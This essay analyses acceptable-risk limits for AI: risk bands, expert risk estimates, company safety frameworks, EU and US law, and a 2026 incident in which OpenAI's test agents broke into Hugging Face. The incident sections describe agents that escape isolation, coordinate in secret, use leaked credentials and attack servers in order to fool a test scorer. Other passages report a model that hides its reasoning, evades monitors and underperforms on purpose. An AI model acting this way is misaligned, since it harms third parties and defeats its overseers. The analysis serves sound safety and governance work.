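Some safety regulators sort risks into bands instead of setting a single limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public exposed to an industrial hazard, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

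Suppose a plant has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 100 people. A new valve would halve that chance for 20 years. It would prevent

$$100 \times \left(\frac{1}{10{,}000} - \frac{1}{20{,}000}\right) \times 20 = 0.1$$

deaths on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, the valve is worth $1 million. The operator should buy it at that price, and probably at $2 million too, because twice the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. This makes the exact probability less important, since the duty to improve applies throughout the middle band.

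Bands for individual risk work badly for global disasters, though. If every person alive faces a one-in-a-million chance of death, each person's risk is "broadly acceptable". With 8 billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths, and if the risk comes from a single event that would kill everyone, it is also a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. A regulator therefore needs a separate limit for disasters that kill many people at once.

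A limit on *total* risk addresses the problem of many small risks adding up. If the world accepted a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe and had 1,000 dangerous projects, each could have a one-in-a-billion share. But someone would have to track the total and refuse the 1,001st project, and no institution has that power worldwide. Smaller shares are also harder to check, because an argument with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed can rarely establish that a risk is as low as one in a billion.

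The case for extra precaution is strongest when the potential loss is permanent and the harm from delay is temporary. Postponing the LHC for a year would have delayed its results by a year, and the physicists could have used the time to look for mistakes. Price argues that the worse a potential disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to investigate, and it is much easier to defend than banning every project for which someone can describe a catastrophe. Delay can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a regulator to approve a treatment.

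Price also suggests a rough limit of about 1 in 10 million on the risk from AI that could threaten the human species, which is his estimate of the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight. He does not say whether the limit would apply to each model, each year or the technology as a whole. If it applied to each model and companies released 1,000 models a year, the total risk could reach 1 in 10,000 a year.

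Another reply is that the people exposed should decide. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing you and the two relatives beside you. The driver at least asks first, so you can refuse, as any sane passenger would.

People object to some risks that pass a cost-benefit test because they did not consent to them. A mountaineer can accept a 1% chance of death, but a stranger who imposes the same chance on the mountaineer's family wrongs them even if nobody dies. Unanimous consent cannot work for a global risk, because one refusal among 8 billion people would again set the acceptable risk at zero, and future generations can't consent. Open review by people outside the project is a more practical substitute. The bomb's designers could not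 offer that during the war because the project was secret. CERN published its reasoning, so outsiders could criticize it, and their criticism improved the argument.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

In May 2025 Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, called on AI companies to calculate the threat from superintelligence, as Compton supposedly did for the atomic bomb. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a *Guardian* report, describes a paper in which he and three students proposed calculating a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes the report's figure for Tegmark's own result, a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*,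 he also wanted several companies to agree on a method, which he thought would create political pressure for safety measures.

One objection is that the name implies a calculation nobody can do. Bethe could start from known physics, such as how fast hot electrons lose energy, but no comparable theory gives the rate at which AI systems escape control. The word "constant" is also misleading, because the probability would change with the system's design, its safeguards and how long a company spent testing it. Press reports also describe the 90% as the probability that AI poses an existential threat, but define the constant as the probability that it escapes control, so companies could agree on a number and still mean different things by it.

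Five companies that used the same method could agree on the number and still be wrong, because they would all share the method's flaws. A company that wants to launch also has a reason to choose assumptions that give a low figure. The companies would need outside reviewers with access to their evidence, and ideally a rival method.

Model uncertainty also pulls very high estimates down. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the argument behind the 90% is flawed, and that the true probability would then be 1%. The overall estimate is

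$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 45.5\%$$

That is about half of Tegmark's figure and still an appalling risk. Even if 90% were too high by a factor of 1,000, the result would be 300 times the limit in the Compton story. This margin is the strongest point in Tegmark's favour, because a very crude calculation is enough to decide about a risk anywhere near his estimate, while a decision about a risk near one in a million may depend on errors nobody can measure. Publishing the calculation would also let others criticise its assumptions, as with the ransomware model.

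### How 272 experts rated severe harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and, for those within their expertise, estimated how likely harm of each severity was by late 2030. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

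If organisations and governments continued as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. They also considered a future with practical, cost-effective safety measures. The average estimates for four of the highest risks were:

| Risk | Current practices (95% interval) | With practical safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
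| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Even with these measures, no risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable".

The definition of catastrophe may make these figures look more alarming than they are. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage, a far smaller loss than a million deaths, and some experts may have been thinking mainly of money. Forecasting tournaments put the chance of AI killing around 800 million people by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%. People who specialise in a risk may also be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as averages of expert beliefs, which nobody has calibrated against real events.

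Nor can anyone simply add the risks together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

If a single event caused all 18, the chance would be only 10%. The categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts did not estimate the combined risk, which is needed to apply a limit on total risk.

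The study also bears on consent because, like the taxi's passengers, the people most exposed to the risks are not the ones in control. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing them to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments.

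## Limits on acceptable risk in AI company policies and law

The developers whom those experts held most responsible for AI risk have mostly written their own rules for it. A frontier safety framework is a company's policy on what it must do before developing or releasing a model that could help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, these frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

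### From a severe harm to a response

The procedure has four steps, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out for cyberattacks, among other dangers:

1. The company names a severe harm. For OpenAI this means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. It chooses a capability that would make the harm more likely, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected software without human help.
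3. It tests for the capability. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Experts can then investigate further.
4. It ties a response to the result. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

Companies use capabilities as triggers because they can test what a model can do before releasing it. It is much harder to estimate how many criminals would use a capability and how often they would succeed. In the misuse calculation that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted from nuclear engineering, the test covers only the first factor, whether the capability exists. Companies assume that the other factors are large enough to matter.

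OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that someone can build a test for it. A serious danger can therefore stay off the main list because nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI keeps a second list for some of these dangers, including a model's ability to deliberately underperform in tests or undermine its own safeguards. In April 2025 it also removed persuasion from the framework, saying the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm.

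Passing a safety test is weaker evidence than failing one. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find tools or instructions that get more out of it.

### What the companies' texts require

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. For Google DeepMind, the table uses the February 2025 text, which Collman, Rogero and Brewer quote at length in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Google DeepMind revised the framework in September 2025, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending its reviews to some large internal deployments.

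| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | Help with known or new chemical and biological weapons; AI in sensitive roles that could carry out sabotage; automated research | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and for reasoning that could undermine human control |
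| What the company has to show | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained (a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone) | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | An adequate safety case before general release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
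| Tolerable probability of harm | None stated | None stated | None stated |

Anthropic and OpenAI do put numbers on capabilities. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. If a year's progress is normally equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace is equivalent to an 81-fold increase ($9 \times 9 = 81$). OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement, called Critical, is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold while still well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

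Anthropic has had trouble defining its threshold, and revised it in April 2026 and again in July. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but with them it stays at the usual pace. The tools have doubled the pace, but under the July text the company has not crossed the threshold, because overall progress has not accelerated. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. That is defensible, but a company could hand over a large share of its research to AI without crossing the threshold.

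At all three companies, the people who decide whether to delay a model work for the company that would lose money from the delay. There are some checks on these decisions. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees them. Anthropic's chief executive has to share each decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must both approve a risk report if a major reason for going ahead is that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

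### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy said that its safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

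An early version of Anthropic's policy included a promise to manage the company's plans and finances so that it could afford to pause. Collman and colleagues noticed that a later version had already left this out. A company that needs revenue from its next model to pay for its computers will find it hard to pause, whatever its policy requires.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a rewritten policy without the unilateral commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company explained that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that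 Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Suppose five companies each run an independent 2% chance of causing the same disaster. The total risk is $1 - 0.98^5$, or 9.6%. If one company stops, the total falls only to 7.8%, and it may rise again if customers and researchers move to a less careful rival. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little. But if all five continue for that reason, the world runs a risk that they could have avoided by stopping together.

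The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research:

- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

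Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that originally worried Anthropic. In that case, the company would only "strongly consider" pausing under its policy. If every developer adopted the same rule, one careless company would release all the others from their commitments.

Commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had, and that some now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written in a personal capacity, defended the change. It pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But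 the post conceded that people could easily have gotten the impression that the promise was binding.

Both sides have a point. The text allowed the company to withdraw its promise to pause, and anyone who relied on that promise could have read this. But a commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and competition is the most predictable reason it would. A promise that the company can withdraw under competitive pressure was therefore never much of a limit. The revision does let the public know this in advance, which is better than discovering it during an emergency.

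The revision also replaced a promise to keep risk below an acceptable level with regular reporting. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is closer to knowingly accepting risks than to banning unacceptable ones, but the reports give critics something specific to examine.

### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

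METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tested this arrangement in October 2026. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

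The argument that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited stops working as models improve. Anthropic's policy accepts a fairly simple argument of this kind while the danger is merely plausible, but calls for evidence about monitoring and the models' behaviour as the danger becomes harder to rule out. METR's review suggests that this further evidence was still weak, so Anthropic could lose its main reason for calling the risk low before it has a good replacement.

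METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong reason to give reviewers access to unredacted reports. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time.

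### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's framework is stricter than Anthropic's at the highest capability level. If a model reaches Critical capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, pointed out that the company had not specified them when it published the framework. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

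Some critics doubted that the framework required much. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025) compared what the text permits with what it claims, and concluded that reducing AI risks would take stronger rules than industry self-regulation. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The company may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

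OpenAI had to apply the framework's top level within 16 months:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. OpenAI later pauses some frontier training for two weeks. |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model, and pauses internal work on it that does not meet stricter security controls. |
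| 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned training run is still on hold. The company plans to revise its framework. |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run under new security requirements. |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are sufficient for release. |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra. |

The rating depended on two kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company acted on preliminary results because it could not rule the capability out, which is sensible when a test can miss things. By September it had more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser.

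The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, later supported the rating. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reported that both models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without help. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is good evidence of what the models can do, but the test did not check whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a customer from using them this way.

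Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how strictly one reads "halt". It did not stop all work on Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training continued and that work resumed in stages as each part met the new requirements. OpenAI could argue that it specified the missing controls during August and stopped any work that did not meet them. But the promised update to the framework was not ready. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, and two weeks later OpenAI's announcement of the Critical rating still linked to the April 2025 version. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework for its new training rules.

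So OpenAI reached the limit before it had finished writing down what to do there. The framework still changed what the company did. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and the framework seems to have helped slow a major product even though it guaranteed nothing. But OpenAI attributed the two-week training pause partly to the break-in at Hugging Face only weeks earlier, so it is hard to say how much the threshold would have achieved by itself.

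Under one of the new rules, monitoring systems check Astra's actions and reasoning whenever it uses tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the systems flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A rule this specific is easier to follow under pressure than an instruction to minimise risk sufficiently, because the staff on duty know what they have to do and by when.

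### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI's evidence that Astra was safe to release consists mainly of comparisons with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Given a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, while Sol refused 59%. That is a big improvement, but attackers can try again. If the attempts were independent, someone who made ten would get past Astra at least once with probability

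$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%$$

and past Sol more than 99% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as systems that scan conversations for abuse and limits on who can use the most advanced cyber features. It is still a long way from a refusal rate to the chance of a disaster.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack their surroundings when they could not solve a task honestly. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Even so, finding no attempts in 100 tests, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence.

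Monitoring the model's written reasoning became a weaker safeguard with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall. Astra can be both better at hiding and less likely to break rules, but the evidence that it breaks fewer rules comes partly from the kind of test that its ability to hide makes less trustworthy.

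OpenAI judged that all this "sufficiently" minimised the risk. The framework does not say how small the risk must be, so anyone who disagrees has no figure to dispute.

### Unjustified confidence, or the best available substitute

Collman and colleagues made this complaint in 2025 about five companies' frameworks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published their essay as the authors' opinion. Collman and colleagues found that no framework stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions. They also found no process for estimating the chance that tests would miss a dangerous capability, that safeguards would fail, or that an unlisted danger would cause the catastrophe.

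Collman and colleagues thought the companies were confusing a list of known dangers with the total risk. Anthropic, for instance, left highly persuasive AI out of the commitments in its 2025 text because nobody understood it well enough. They argued that a lack of understanding does not justify leaving it out, though a well-supported claim that the risk is below some stated level would. They noted that the oil industry requires managers to sign off on each documented risk or have a plan to reduce it, and uses accidents and near misses to find risks that were not on the list.

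Collman and colleagues believe that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but their argument about the frameworks doesn't depend on that belief. Part of the argument is now out of date. They reviewed OpenAI's 2023 framework, and the 2025 version acknowledges that tests give only a lower bound. Anthropic's risk reports must now include an assessment of overall risk. But neither company has added a tolerable probability.

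Defenders of the frameworks can reply that capability limits stand in for probabilities that nobody can yet estimate. A limit on probability is only as good as the estimate, and estimates can be badly wrong, as when NASA's managers underestimated the chance of losing a space shuttle. Teams with very different estimates of the chance of a cyber catastrophe can still agree that a model has broken into a hardened browser.

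This is a good reason to use capabilities as the trigger. It is a weaker reason to publish no estimates at all, since some of the missing numbers can be measured. Suppose 20% of new models have a dangerous capability. A company's tests miss it in 10% of those models, and raise a false alarm for 5% of the rest. Among the models that pass, the share that have the capability is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.10}{0.20 \times 0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.95} \approx 2.6\%$$

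If releasing one of them without extra safeguards had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, each release after a clean test would carry a risk of about 1 in 39,000. The 1-in-1,000 figure is a guess, but the company can roughly measure the 10% by training some models to have a capability and hide it, then counting how many its testers catch. Publishing that rate would answer part of the criticism.

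### Banned practices and justified risks in the EU

EU law contains two different ideas of an intolerable risk. The first is behind Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI that the European Commission describes as posing "unacceptable risk". The list adopted in 2024 had eight practices, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, scraping images indiscriminately to build face recognition databases, and predicting that someone will commit a crime based only on their personality or profile.

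A company cannot defend a banned practice by showing that its benefits exceed its harms, or that harm is unlikely. Some bans have written exceptions or conditions. For example, police may use live face recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child. The bank from earlier sections may not use AI to infer its call-centre workers' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The same ban does not cover inferring customers' emotions, because it applies only to workplaces and schools. Such bans are easy to enforce because nobody has to estimate a probability, but they only work for practices that lawmakers can describe in advance.

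The second idea applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whose danger comes from what they might do across millions of uses. The Act requires their developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to identify systemic risks, write scenarios for each, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also decide in advance what level of risk it would accept, justify those criteria, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if the remaining risk meets the criteria.

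This is close to requiring the company to answer Kaplan and Garrick's three questions and act on the answers. But the company sets its own criteria, and may base them on capabilities instead of probabilities. It could therefore meet the Code with thresholds much like those in its existing framework. The Commission can challenge a weak justification, but it has no official number to compare it with.

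The Code fills one gap by requiring every signatory to assess harmful manipulation, along with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework three months before the Code appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices meet European and Californian rules and serves as its public summary under the Code. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy and can go further than the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. Outsiders should therefore check which document contains a promise, because a company may have more freedom to change a voluntary one.

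The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines only since 2 August 2026. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

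### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents within 15 days. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework sets a higher threshold, starting at thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

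The law sets no limit on how likely such a disaster may be. A company that ignores its published framework can face a fine, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore withdraw a promise that has become burdensome, as Anthropic did.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.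 Those audits begin in 2028.

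## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In May 2026, less than two months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, METR warned of roughly this kind of event. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally during that period. METR judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

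OpenAI took part in the assessment, and METR sent the participants a draft a week before the planned publication date. The July attack is therefore a good test of whether a structured description of a danger stops an organisation from being surprised by it.

### How close the warning came

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence behind the judgement. Agents could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were weaker at stealth and strategy. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. Companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort.

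Most of this fits what happened in July. The agents were stuck on hard tasks, and there is little sign that they were seeking lasting power. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). With OpenAI, that makes three of the four companies METR had assessed.

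The July agents don't quite match METR's definition, though. OpenAI had launched them and knew they were running, but it hadn't permitted them to contact each other, access the internet or carry out the attack. METR had also been assessing what agents might do inside AI companies, whereas OpenAI's agents damaged another company. The group is also hard to call small, since about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised communication.

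METR had also thought that agents could not hide a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The July incident barely tested this, because nobody was looking for the agents during the 11 days they went unnoticed, and they made little effort to hide from people. Once OpenAI investigated, it connected the agents to the break-in within about a day.

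The word "plausibly" also makes METR's judgement hard to score as a forecast, because it could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance. METR deserves credit for describing the type of event, but a company could read the summary without learning how urgent the danger was.

### The attack day by day

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and use flaws in software. It had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure the most they could do, and it meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other. OpenAI gives its account in a technical report. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

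| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests after a security repair and begins launching tens of thousands of agents. |
| 8 | Agents reach the internet. That night one of them leaves a request for help on a shared internal service, which becomes the main message board. |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed online, and shares them. |
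| 11 | Agents extract data from Hugging Face's production servers in the early morning and run their own commands there by the afternoon. |
| 12 | At about 01:30, many agents stop at once, including the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and then to the connection with Hugging Face. |
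| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role. |

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use in a version with more safeguards.

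Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting it. But they had read the paper describing the test, and their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check their method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check the method, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

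The evidence about motive is decent but not conclusive. An AI system labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it picked one main motive for each agent, about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. If the investigators are right, keeping answer keys off Hugging Face would have removed only the weaker motive.

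### Warnings that changed little

With hindsight, OpenAI traced the behaviour back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the shared service, and to 12 May, when another left a note there asking for a missing file. It would be unfair to count these as warnings, because OpenAI found them only when it searched its records after the attack. But its staff saw several other signs at the time:

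| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to a hacking test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue | OpenAI does not give their reasons |
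| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took it offline, revoked credentials, fixed the known flaw and restarted tests on 7 July | They repaired the flaw without grasping what the agents were doing together |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected | Nobody had yet connected the intrusion to the tests |

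The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the outage came six days before. Both reached people whose job was to respond.

The agents were supposed to be hacking, which helps explain the June decision. Scanning a network would look alarming in an accounting program but is fairly normal in a hacking test, so staff may have seen the alert as a sign that the test was working. They should have been worried by where the scanning took place, and by the fact that agents meant to be isolated were exchanging notes.

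A responder also needs to know how much a pause is worth. Suppose that stopping the test for two days costs $500,000, and that an escape would cost $50 million. If a pause would prevent the escape, it is worth making whenever the chance of escape $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{\$0.5\text{ million}}{\$50\text{ million}} = 1\%$$

An on-call engineer can't settle those figures during an alert. Someone senior has to set them beforehand, or turn them into a rule such as "stop the run if isolated agents are communicating".

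The July repair failed for a different reason. Fixing the known flaw would probably have been enough for an ordinary bug, but the agents looked for another route, as the bank's payment agent did after the bank blocked its first workaround. They were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest agents in the investigators' records started running.

OpenAI's two accounts describe its responsibility slightly differently. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a statement OpenAI published the same day, says that they "should have". The second wording is fairer, at least about 5 July, because by then OpenAI knew that someone had taken control of an internal service during a hacking test.

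As with the Davis-Besse memo before Three Mile Island, the people who had the information were not the ones with the power to change the operation. METR's report described the danger to companies, but somebody at OpenAI still had to turn "rogue deployment" into an instruction for the person who answered the alert on 27 June.

### Whether monitoring covered the tests

OpenAI's ordinary security tools, which monitored its network and accounts, covered these evaluations and produced the alerts in June and July. OpenAI also had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of cheating or sabotage. These monitors ran on many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

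That left a serious gap, because the agents were often explicit in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

This is probably true, but it shows less than it seems to. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. A monitor adjusted after an attack ought to recognise the same attack, so a fairer test would use a different kind of misconduct. An alert also doesn't stop anything by itself, as the events of 27 June show.

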